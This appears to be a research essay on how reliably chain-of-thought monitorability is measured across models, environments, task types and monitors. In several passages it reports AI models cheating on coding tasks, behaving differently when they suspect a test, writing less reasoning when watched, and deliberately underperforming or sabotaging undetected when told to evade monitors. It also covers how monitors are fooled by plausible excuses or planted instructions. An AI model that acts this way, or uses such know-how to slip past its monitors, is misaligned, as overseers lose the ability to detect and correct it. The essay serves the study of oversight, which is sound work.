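Labeling errors can give two equally monitorable models different scores. In this example, the monitor's real true positive rate is 0.80 and its real true negative rate is 0.90 for both models, so each should score 0.72. For the first model, one in ten of the supposed hacks is a genuine solution, which lowers the measured true positive rate to 0.73 and the score to 0.66. The second model is better at programming, and half of its supposed hacks are genuine solutions, so its measured true positive rate is 0.45 and its score is about 0.41. The resulting gap is 0.25. In an average over ten environments, this one environment would contribute 0.025, or half of the gap between models A and B.

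Bad labels of this kind penalise models that are better at programming, because they find more genuine solutions, and models that rarely cheat, because more of their passing runs are genuine. More runs on the same problems would not help, since the wrong labels would recur.

The replication doesn't establish how much this affects OpenAI's own results, because it used a different model and the replicators warn that the rates may vary substantially between models. GPT-5.4 Thinking's score on Impossible tasks went up, so if better programming did lower it, something else raised it by more. But the replication does undermine the assumption behind the label, so anyone comparing two models on these tasks would need to check a sample of each model's passing runs.

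### What the environments are a sample of

Even with perfect labels, a developer must still decide what a set of environments represents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which applies generalizability theory to agent leaderboards, states that reliability depends on what is being measured, the range of conditions the score is meant to represent, and the evaluation design, rather than on the benchmark alone. For a company using monitors, the conditions that matter most are presumably those of its models' real work. OpenAI's environments vary in subject, tools and type of label, but they are all tests, which many models now recognise.

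AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, gives two more examples from AISI's account. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The OpenAI finding is the most directly relevant to monitorability because it concerns the text that the monitor reads.

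A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to separate suspicion from changed behavior by examining signals inside its models. Anthropic connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that this doesn't show how the awareness changed the choices, or by how much.

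A small experiment suggests that the same change to an environment can affect one model much more than its predecessor. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice used an environment that tempts models to cheat, and added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests.

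These cheating rates would also affect a monitorability score. In 1,000 runs, Fable 5.2 would cheat in about 340 without the line and 70 with it. If the monitor caught 80% of the cases, adding the line would raise the standard error of the true positive rate from about 0.02 to 0.05. The 70 remaining cases might also be unrepresentative, for example if the model kept cheating only where it didn't classify the shortcut as cheating. Its reasoning would then contain less evidence of intent than in ordinary use.

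Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. The effect of suspecting a test may therefore depend on what a model thinks is being tested, which could easily vary between environments.

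Averaging over more environments would even out the part of the score that varies between them. It would not remove a behavior that a model shows in every test but not in real use. In generalizability theory, the setting is a facet with two conditions, test and use, and the suite includes only the first. The calculation therefore counts any difference between models that appears only in tests as part of the model effect, just as it does when a model's style happens to suit the only monitor.

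The invented scores gave a model component of 0.0025 and a residual of 0.0133. Suppose that 0.0010 of the model component comes from differences that exist only in tests. The share of variation in the models' averages that carries over to real use is then

0.0015 / (0.0025 + 0.0133 / number of environments)

| Number of environments | Coefficient the testers would calculate | Share that carries over to real use |
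|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With 40 environments, the testers could reasonably trust their ranking of how the models perform on the test, but nearly half of the variation behind that ranking would be irrelevant to real use. They couldn't detect this from the test scores alone, because estimating the 0.0010 requires data from the other setting.

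Hsu and Arnesen obtained such data for safety decisions by finding production cases that posed a comparable choice, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap. Doing the same for monitorability would be harder. A monitor can read a chain of thought from real work as easily as one from a test, but someone also has to determine what the model did, and real work lacks the planted hints and known solutions that provide the labels in a test environment.

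## Whether different task types measure the same thing

The hints and known solutions that testers plant in an environment provide the labels, but they also limit what a correct prediction can mean. These limits differ between OpenAI's three task types, so a model could score 0.72 on both an intervention test and an outcome-property test without being equally easy to monitor in both.

### What each type can establish

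Intervention tests use evidence from many runs to establish that something influenced a model's answers. In the earlier example, the hint accounted for at least three quarters of the hinted answers, but nobody could tell which ones. The scoring therefore gives a monitor full credit for true positives if it flags at least three quarters of those answers, whichever ones it picks. If the model instead gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs without the hint and 80% with it, the total effect is only 0.20, so the monitor needs to flag just a quarter of the hinted answers for full credit. A monitor may therefore have an easier job with a model that hints sway less.

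Process tests establish that a model probably followed a known route. In GPQA Physics, annotators have listed the combinations of theorems that solve each problem, and the monitor names the theorems it finds in the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports the share of correct answers for which the monitor finds at least one complete route. Wrong answers can't serve as negative cases, because the model may have chosen the right theorem and then made an algebra mistake. The test therefore has no true negative rate and doesn't penalise a monitor for naming theorems the model didn't use. A monitor that named every theorem would score 1.00 on this measure, while one that flags every run scores zero on g-mean2. A monitor that is good at physics might also raise its score by working out the theorem from the question alone. Conversely, an accurate monitor looks wrong when the model finds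 a valid route that isn't on the list.

Outcome-property tests give every run its own label, so testers can calculate both rates directly. In Flaky Tools, for example, a model gets questions about a chart but not the chart itself. The monitor reads the reasoning without the final answer and predicts whether the model will bluff or admit that the image is missing. This is close to what a monitor would do in deployment. These tests also need reliable labels, which the impossible coding tasks often lack, and models that misbehave often enough to supply positive cases.

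Even the scoring formula can differ between task types. *The First Few Tokens Matter* uses a separate formula for each type. A monitor with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a true negative rate of 0.90 would score 0.72 on g-mean2, 0.85 on the geometric mean that the study uses for Flaky Tools, and 0.80 on a process test, where only the true positive rate counts.

### Task type in the score equation

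To separate the effect of task type from that of individual environments, the score equation needs another term. With a single monitor, and *t* for task type, it becomes

X = μ + ν(m) + ν(t) + ν(mt) + ν(e:t) + ν(me:t)

The colon in ν(e:t) means "within". Each environment belongs to only one type, which measurement specialists call nesting, so ν(e:t) compares an environment with others of its type. The new interaction, ν(mt), is a model's advantage across a whole type. For example, one model might readily mention outside influences on its answers but skip steps in its solutions, while another does the opposite. The last term combines a model's advantage in a particular environment with noise.

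The invented scores gave a model component of 0.0025 and a residual of 0.0133. Suppose that 0.0040 of that residual is really interaction between model and type, which leaves 0.0093. A suite has three types with *n* environments in each. If the types are a random sample of possible types, any advantage tied to a type counts as error when ranking models:

0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0040/3 + 0.0093/3n)

If the three types are the only ones of interest, and therefore fixed, the same advantage is part of what the average is meant to measure, and moves into the numerator:

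(0.0025 + 0.0040/3) / (0.0025 + 0.0040/3 + 0.0093/3n)

| Environments per type | Coefficient, types random | Coefficient, types fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 0.65 | 1.00 |

If analysts treat the three task types as a random sample of possible types, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.65, however many environments the testers build, because they still have only three types. An analyst who ignored types would get 0.69 for the suite of twelve environments, which is too high for generalizing to new task types and too low for generalizing to new environments within the same three types.

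Treating task types as fixed suits a claim such as "averaged over these three kinds of test, model A is easier to monitor than model B", or a developer's record of how successive models do on the same suite. A claim that A's reasoning is easier to monitor in general, including for kinds of behaviour that no current test covers, requires treating the types as random. OpenAI's concern about detecting many forms of misaligned behaviour is similarly broad. Such a general claim is hard to support because the types, like the environments, are not a random sample, and three are too few to estimate the interaction between model and type with any precision. Treating the types as fixed, and limiting the claim to those tested, is usually easier to defend.

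Combining the task types into one score also requires choosing weights. *The First Few Tokens Matter* uses six tests, of which four are interventions, one is a process test and one is an outcome-property test. A plain average would give interventions two thirds of the weight just because they are easier to build.

### Whether neutral tests bear on misbehaviour

The researchers who replicated the impossible coding tasks think that only outcome-property tests are very informative about catching misbehaviour. They argue that intervention tests show at best how well a model communicates the factors that affect its answers, and that process tests show how fully it spells out its steps. A model with both skills might still not write down a plan to sabotage a codebase, because it may have a reason to hide cheating that it doesn't have when proving a theorem.

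This is a good argument against treating a high score on theorems as reassurance about cheating. It is weaker as an argument about task types, because those differ in how testers establish the label, not in whether the behaviour is harmful. Two of the intervention tests in *The First Few Tokens Matter* involve conduct a developer would want to catch. One gives the model an incentive to answer questions wrongly on purpose, and the other, Scruples, pushes it towards an incorrect moral judgement. It would be better to separate neutral tests, where the monitor predicts something harmless, from tests of misconduct.

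The main argument for neutral tests is that they can still produce data when models behave well. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's public tests on two Google models. Gemma 4 writes one word fragment at a time, whereas DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, so more of its computation is hidden. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one outcome-property test, so a monitor had nothing to catch. The researchers' conclusion that the two models are similarly monitorable therefore rests entirely on intervention and process tests. Neutral tests can also fail to produce usable data. The comparison excludes five intervention datasets because at least one model did not respond enough to the intervention.

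The shortage of positive cases may get worse as alignment improves. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better or that its misbehaviour is harder to see, and OpenAI reports that Astra's monitorability fell. Process tests, by contrast, tend to provide more cases as models get stronger, because stronger models solve more problems.

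Testers can also get positive cases by instructing the model to produce them. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Such tests are better evidence of what a model can hide when told to than of what it would hide on its own.

Neutral tests may also work as an early warning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests treating the chain of thought less as a model's account of its reasoning than as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. If a model stopped needing the scratchpad for difficult physics, it might soon be able to plan difficult sabotage without it too, and a process test could detect the change before any sabotage occurred. The same test would probably miss a model that still wrote out its physics reasoning but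 had learned to leave any mention of cheating out of its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends developing both direct tests of monitoring and tests of the properties that make monitoring possible.

A correlation could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would score the same models on several neutral environments and several environments involving misconduct, and see whether the models that do well on one set also do well on the other. In the invented example, the correlation between models' universe scores on any two types would be

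0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0040) = 0.38

At a correlation of about 0.39, models' scores on one task type would account for only about 15% of the variation in their scores on the other. At 0.9, they would account for 81%, and a developer could reasonably substitute neutral tests when misconduct is too rare to measure.

Noise would lower the observed correlation, so the researchers would have to correct for it. If the two averages had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, for instance, an observed correlation of 0.39 would correspond to about 0.71 without noise. The researchers would also need to include some models trained to hide misconduct, because a high correlation among models with nothing to hide wouldn't show that the neutral score falls when a model starts to hide things.

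### Legibility and coverage as a further type

The legibility and coverage ratings that Emmons and colleagues proposed in October 2025 don't fit any of OpenAI's three types. The language model that gives the ratings isn't predicting a property, and there is no label to compare its ratings with.

The researchers used hard problems from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, ARC AGI and AIME, on the theory that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve them. On an easy problem, the text might be a justification written after the model had already reached its answer. They also dropped wrong answers, because a confused model tends to write poor reasoning and its score would partly reflect its ability.

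Some scoring rules reflect the assumption that the reader asked the question. Clear German reasoning about an English question gets zero for legibility, though it can get full marks for coverage. A model that openly guesses the answer to a multiple-choice question also gets full marks for coverage, since the reader knows what it did. The researchers accept that a model could exploit this by reasoning silently and claiming to have guessed.

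Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the main ratings. The researchers repeated the ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether Pro's ratings were biased towards its own text. The table shows average ratings as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility (rated by Pro) | Legibility (rated by Flash) | Coverage (rated by Pro) | Coverage (rated by Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
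| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

The two raters rank the models in the same order for legibility, but for coverage they disagree on the order of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both raters are Google models, so the check can't rule out that they prefer the style of Google's models in general.

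The few flaws are more informative than the averages. The rater found that some chains of thought from GPT-OSS 120B never mentioned the final solution, and that Qwen3 235B sometimes seemed to guess a crucial step while hiding that it was guessing. Both flaws matter for monitoring. But every model scored so close to the maximum that the ratings are better suited to detecting a large deterioration, as Emmons and colleagues intended, than to ranking current models. By comparison, the twelve models in *The First Few Tokens Matter* scored between 0.18 and 0.91 on a test that added hints to GPQA questions.

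### How far rival measures agree

Two papers suggest that agreement between measures depends heavily on how similar they are. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which examines faithfulness in different languages, compares three versions of one measure and finds a correlation of at least 0.67 between every pair across individual responses. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares measures built on different ideas and finds correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30. The paper presents these low correlations as evidence that its own measure adds new information, but they could equally mean that some of the measures are noisy or invalid. They also come from one small model on one dataset. Neither result shows whether the measures would rank models in the same order.

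*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three methods to judge how often twelve open models acknowledged in their reasoning a hint that had changed their answer, and compared the resulting rankings. Across 10,276 such cases, a search for set phrases found acknowledgment in 74%. The figure rose to 83% when a panel of language models also reviewed the cases the search had missed, and it was 70% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the search and panel combined but seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between these two orders was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation.

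Young attributes the disagreement mainly to different standards. The search only checked whether the text mentioned the hint, but Claude had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The three methods disagreed even on the same text from the same kind of test, so tests of different types could easily disagree more.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports a more encouraging result. Its g-mean2 scores on science, code and general questions correlated strongly with each other, and somewhat less with scores on mathematics. But all the tests used hint-based interventions, so the result covers different subjects within a single task type. The study also compared successive versions of only two models during training, and scores that rise together during training will correlate even if they measure different things. Its analysis attributes the gains mainly to more predictable responses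 and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the written reasoning. A rising score on hint tests therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the answer depends more on the reasoning.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* has the most relevant data, because it covers all three of OpenAI's types. Ranking the twelve models by its published scores gives these correlations:

| Tests compared | Task types | Rank correlation |
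|---|---|---|
| GPQA with hints and GPQA Physics | Intervention and process | 0.39 |
| GPQA Physics and Flaky Tools | Process and outcome-property | 0.39 |
| GPQA with hints and Flaky Tools | Intervention and outcome-property | −0.16 |
| GPQA with hints and deliberate wrong answers | Both intervention | −0.54 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, came tenth on GPQA with hints but tied for first on Flaky Tools. These figures offer little support for substituting one task type for another, but they don't show that the types measure different things either. With only twelve models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8 could plausibly produce the observed 0.39. The GPQA Physics scores are also bunched between 0.87 and 0.96.

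The study has only one process test and one outcome-property test, so it can't show whether a disagreement comes from the type of test or from the particular environment. The strongest disagreement, in the last row, is between two tests of the same type. The second test in that row is very noisy, with a standard error of about 0.4 for some models, but the row is still no evidence that tests of one type agree better with each other than with the rest.

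A weak monitor can also hide a real relationship. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a measure of legibility with how well small models could spot mistaken reasoning, and finds no strong correlation on GPQA. The monitors averaged between 52% and 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Monitors that were almost guessing could hardly have benefited from easier reasoning, even if some models produced it.

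### When to report a profile

A profile gives a model's score on each type separately. Two models in *The First Few Tokens Matter* show what an average can hide.

| Model | GPQA with hints | Flaky Tools | GPQA Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The averages are equal, but a company worried about agents that pretend to have seen a missing file would find MiniMax-M3 easier to monitor. The gap on Flaky Tools is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap on the hint test is smaller than its standard error and might disappear in a repeat. A profile needs to include these standard errors so that readers don't mistake noise for strengths and weaknesses.

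Scoring each task type separately is less precise than averaging across types, because each score rests on fewer environments. In the invented example with four environments per type, the coefficient is 0.74 for a single type and 0.83 for the average over three fixed types. Separate scores are still worth reporting when the interaction between model and type is large compared with the differences between models, as it is in the invented example. They are also worth reporting when the types use different formulas, which makes their average hard to interpret, or when a decision depends on one kind of behaviour. If models keep nearly the same order on every type, the average is more precise and loses little information.

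Guan and colleagues already plot results for each task type and each environment in the public part of OpenAI's suite. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) would add indicators that go beyond these task types. It describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions and proposes separate indicators for them. When several indicators deteriorate at once, the earliest broken condition in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. The paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them discloses all the indicators it recommends.

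## How the choice of monitor changes the score

Every figure in a monitorability profile also depends on which monitor read the transcripts. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, the 2026 replication of the impossible coding tasks, notes that a common definition of monitorability "entangles" how clearly a model writes with how well the monitor understands it. Changing the monitor will therefore usually change the scores, and it may change which model ranks first.

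### Strict monitors and selective ones

Suppose that three monitors read the same transcripts, from a large number of environments, and give these invented average scores.

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Model C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Monitor 2 gives every model a score 0.10 lower than monitor 1 does. In the score equation this is a monitor effect, ν(j), and it doesn't change the ranking or the gaps between models. It can change whether a model meets a developer's threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, model B passes with monitor 1 and fails with monitor 2. The effect would also distort a comparison between an old model's score and a new one's if the developer changed monitors between the two releases.

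Monitor 3 reads model B better than monitor 1 does and reads model A worse, so B moves ahead of A. This interaction between model and monitor, ν(mj), is the only kind of lasting difference between monitors that changes a ranking averaged over many shared environments.

A strict monitor, meaning one that flags runs readily, does not necessarily lower every score equally. Suppose the same monitor reads runs from two models, first with a low threshold for flagging a run and then with a high one. The blunt model's reasoning often mentions cheating, even in runs where the model does not cheat, while the euphemistic model's reasoning seldom mentions it.

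| Model and threshold | True positive rate | True negative rate | g-mean2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, low threshold | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Euphemistic, low threshold | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Blunt, high threshold | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Euphemistic, high threshold | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The euphemistic model looks easier to monitor at the low threshold and much harder at the high one, although the text and the monitor's interpretation of it are the same at both. OpenAI reported something similar for GPT-6 Astra in Impossible Coding Tasks, attributing most of the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol to the monitor's threshold. It also traced a fall in the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, to the monitor.

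METR removes most of this effect in the prototype test described in *Early work on monitorability evaluations*. The monitor gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and METR sets a separate threshold for each pairing of model and monitor so that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of innocent runs. The true negative rate is then about 0.95 for every pairing, and any remaining differences are in how much the monitor catches. The method needs many innocent runs. With 120, only about six determine the threshold, and in the worst cases METR's uncertainty intervals grew to about 50 percentage points.

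### Misreading the model and misjudging the act

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) distinguishes two sources of monitor error. An ideal monitor would have the prompt, the chain of thought, the exact probability of each output the model could produce, and the correct rule for deciding whether an output counts as, say, a reward hack. It would still make mistakes if the reasoning left out something relevant, and those mistakes come from the model. A real monitor makes further errors because it has to approximate both the model's behaviour and the rule.

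The information gap is the error in predicting the model's output from its reasoning. A monitor that can't interpret a model's private shorthand has a large information gap. The elicitation error is the error in judging the output, and it would remain even if the monitor predicted the output perfectly. For example, a monitor might correctly predict that a model will raise the time limit in a test file but misclassify this as ordinary debugging.

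Anwar and colleagues measure both errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. They show that

loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

where the loss is relative to the ideal monitor. If the two errors add up to 0.02, the real monitor's accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the ideal. If they add up to 0.5, the bound reaches 100 points and rules nothing out. The bound also concerns accuracy, so it gives little protection to g-mean2 when misbehaviour is rare.

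The distinction is more useful than the bound because the two errors have different remedies. A tester can narrow the information gap by choosing a monitor that resembles the model, or by training the monitor on that model's reasoning and outputs. To reduce elicitation error, the tester can use a more capable monitor, give it more computation, or improve how the question is asked.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, because these models are poor at hiding messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. They point to known failures in which a plausible excuse distracted the monitor or instructions planted in the text took control of it. METR's transcripts fit this. All but the weakest monitors were generally good at recounting what had happened and noticing behaviour unrelated to the task, but they often didn't rate that behaviour as suspicious enough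 to flag.

On nine tasks collected by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 fell short as a monitor when the data differed from the examples available beforehand, and simpler methods often did better. One of those methods only counts how often words appear, so the text must have contained usable evidence that GPT-5.2 missed. Some of the tasks involve predicting what a model will do next, and failures on those are closer to an information gap than to an elicitation error. The researchers present these tasks because the monitor struggles with them, so the results don't show how common such failures are.

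Information gaps and elicitation error can both affect a ranking. An information gap depends on how well a particular monitor anticipates a particular model, so it tends to produce an interaction between the two. Elicitation error could lower every model's score equally, but not if some models produce more borderline cases than others. A monitor that uses too broad a definition of misconduct has little effect on the score of a model whose honest runs look routine, but greatly lowers the score of one whose honest runs look odd.

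Using a model as its own monitor removes the information gap by construction. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to conceal its reasoning was its own best monitor. But self-monitoring is a poor way to compare models, because each model would have a different monitor, and model A might score higher than model B just because A is better at monitoring. Testers could avoid this by having every model monitor every model's transcripts, including its own. The resulting table would show which models are easy to monitor and which are good at monitoring.

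### What the monitor can handle and what it sees

METR's test gives an agent a main task and a side task that it has to complete without alerting the monitor. More capable monitors caught more of these side tasks. METR measures capability by time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would take to do the longest software tasks a model can complete.

Some weak monitors failed more often on transcripts from particular agents. As a monitor, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to process 23% of the runs because the transcripts were too long, and DeepSeek R1 failed on 8.7%. METR gave each failed run a suspicion score of zero. The agents that caused the most failures were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their reasoning included, so writing more could make a model look harder to monitor. METR plans to split long transcripts into pieces, which should remove this effect.

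What the monitor sees also affects models differently. METR compared catch rates, averaged over monitors, with and without access to reasoning.

| Agent | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | 6 points |

Claude is easier to catch than GPT-5 when the monitor can't see the reasoning, and GPT-5 is marginally easier to catch when it can. This reversal is weak evidence about the two models, because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning and the two rows cover different selections of runs. But it shows how a model that is easy to catch from its actions could rank above another model under one monitor and below it under a different one.

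Filtering the information a monitor sees can work better than showing it everything. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, filtering helped in seven of eight pairings of monitor and environment, while showing only the actions was worst in five and never best.

OpenAI's published results don't all give the monitor the same information. The plots that Guan and colleagues released for GPT-5.4 Thinking show a monitor that sees only reasoning. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reported results for a full-context monitor, which sees both reasoning and actions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that these scores were significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. This suggests that Astra did not merely move the evidence from its reasoning into its actions, because a monitor that saw both should then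 have lost little.

The labels for what a monitor sees also need checking. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes its "action-only" monitor as seeing both the reasoning and the actions. This is probably a mistake, but taken literally, it describes what OpenAI calls full context. The study's score also omits the true negative rate, so a monitor that flags more readily can only raise the score, whereas it could raise or lower g-mean2.

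### Rewording the question and changing it

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* measures the effect of a judge's instructions on its judgments. Three language models judged whether each of 141 benchmark responses to hazardous requests was safe. Messing worded the instructions in five ways, used three settings for the randomness of the judges' output, and repeated each combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 judgments.

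Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 43.9% of the variation, while prompt wording accounted for less than 5%. The judges roughly agreed on how many responses were safe but disagreed about which ones. Since 94% of the responses were rated safe, a small number of borderline cases produced most of this disagreement.

A monitor's prompt can still affect the score, despite the low figure for wording. That figure comes from paraphrases that a language model wrote to have the same meaning, and Messing treats it as a lower bound. Prompts can also differ in substance, for example if one tells the monitor to look for anything suspicious and another for a specific kind of scheming. OpenAI found that a mismatch of this sort between monitor and grader distorted its Anti-Scheming scores. Young shows how much the question can matter in judging chains of thought. When the hint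 was an answer suggested by a user or authority, phrase search and a panel of models together found an acknowledgment in 97% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4, given a stricter question, found one in only 54%. For another kind of hint, the figures were 81% and 78%.

The 43.9% can't be used as an estimate of the interaction between model and monitor. The object of measurement in Messing's analysis is the item, a request together with one model's response to it. Four models supplied about 35 responses each. Suppose two judges disagree about ten of one model's responses. If each judge is the more lenient one in five cases, they give that model the same safety rate. If one judge is more lenient in all ten, its rate for the model is about 29 percentage points higher. The judges may then rank the four models differently if their disagreements about the other models cancel out. Item-by-judge disagreement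 can be large in both cases. Messing notes that the analysis leaves out interactions between the judge and the model under test.

The exact percentage also varies with the panel of judges. In a separate comparison, it was 23.8% for the original three judges, 28.3% for three open-weight models and 60.6% for three leading proprietary models. Capable judges may therefore still disagree about borderline cases.

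### The ceiling with one monitor

When testers with a single monitor average each model's scores over *n* environments, the interaction between model and environment and the residual both shrink as *n* grows, but the interaction between model and monitor doesn't. When the aim is a ranking that would hold with other monitors as well, the generalizability coefficient is

σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mj) + (σ²(me) + σ²(mej)) / n]

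As *n* grows without limit, the last term in the denominator disappears and leaves

σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mj)]

This value, the single-monitor ceiling, is approximately the correlation testers should expect between the models' scores from two different monitors if each monitor could read an unlimited number of environments.

The earlier example with twelve invented scores used only one monitor, so its model component of 0.0025 included any interaction between model and monitor. Suppose 0.0005 of that was interaction, leaving 0.0020 for the models themselves. The residual is still 0.0133.

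| Number of environments | Coefficient for this monitor only | Coefficient for monitors in general |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The testers would see only the middle column, because they can't estimate the model-by-monitor interaction variance of 0.0005 with data from one monitor. Even with unlimited environments, this interaction gives the difference between two models' scores a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.0005), or about 0.03. Model A's 0.05 lead over B is only about one and a half times that.

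Averaging the score over several monitors divides the interaction variance by the number of monitors. This raises the ceiling to 0.0020 / (0.0020 + 0.00025) = 0.89 with two monitors and 0.94 with four.

Young's published rates allow a rough calculation on real chains of thought, because three methods judged the same text from twelve models. The arithmetic from the twelve-score example gives typical differences of about 17 percentage points between models, 6 between methods, and 8 for the interaction. The ceiling is about 0.80. Two of the methods share the phrase search, so they agree more than independent methods would. Leaving out the method that uses only the phrase search lowers the ceiling to about 0.77.

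These figures are borrowed from a different kind of measurement, in which the methods looked for acknowledgments of hints and had no true labels to match. They also depend heavily on which models are compared. Young's models ranged from acknowledging hints very often to very rarely, which makes the model component large. Among the seven models with the highest average rates, the same calculation gives a ceiling of only about 0.2. An estimate from seven models is very rough, but developers usually want to compare models with similar scores, and a ceiling calculated from a more varied group is likely to be too high for them.

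### Evidence from judges of answer quality

Atul Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* (September 2026) used about 350,000 judgments to measure such ceilings for benchmarks in which language models grade answers. Nine judges graded answers from 42 systems on each of three public question sets, using a scale from 0 to 5, and repeated every judgment three times. Anand selected a fourth set of questions because systems' scores on them differed widely.

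Three of the nine judges were there to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a duplicate of another judge, accessed through a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the panel a practitioner would realistically use.

| Question set | Ceiling with nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
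| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.746 | 0.929 |

A common target for reliability is 0.8. With one judge from the panel of nine, none of the four sets could reach that target, no matter how many questions the testers added. With one of the six current judges, only MT-Bench fell short, by a small margin. Reaching 0.8 on MT-Bench with 30 questions took 25 judges from the larger panel or five from the smaller one. The highest achievable reliability therefore depends on which judges count as acceptable, and a reliability figure is hard to interpret unless its author identifies those judges.

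Anand made the 42 systems by combining 14 models with three prompt configurations each. When the analysis treats the model as the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling for MT-Bench falls from 0.600 to 0.404. The lower figure is the closer parallel to a monitorability suite, which also compares models.

Changing the question put to judges raised the ceiling more than adding judges did. When Anand replaced the general 0–5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised it to 0.986 (uncertainty interval 0.934 to 1.000), in a smaller test with 11 systems and four judges. In this format, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so testers need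 to present every pair in both orders.

The algebra behind the ceiling applies unchanged to monitors, but the numbers don't. Judges of answer quality can differ in taste. One who prefers brevity and one who prefers detail may always rank two systems differently, and nobody can show that either is wrong. Monitors are scored against labels, which limits how far their scores can differ. Two monitors that matched every label would both score 1.00 on every model, leaving no interaction between monitor and model, and two that always scored above 0.90 could never differ by more than 0.10. Good monitors with good labels should therefore have a smaller interaction than good judges of answer quality.

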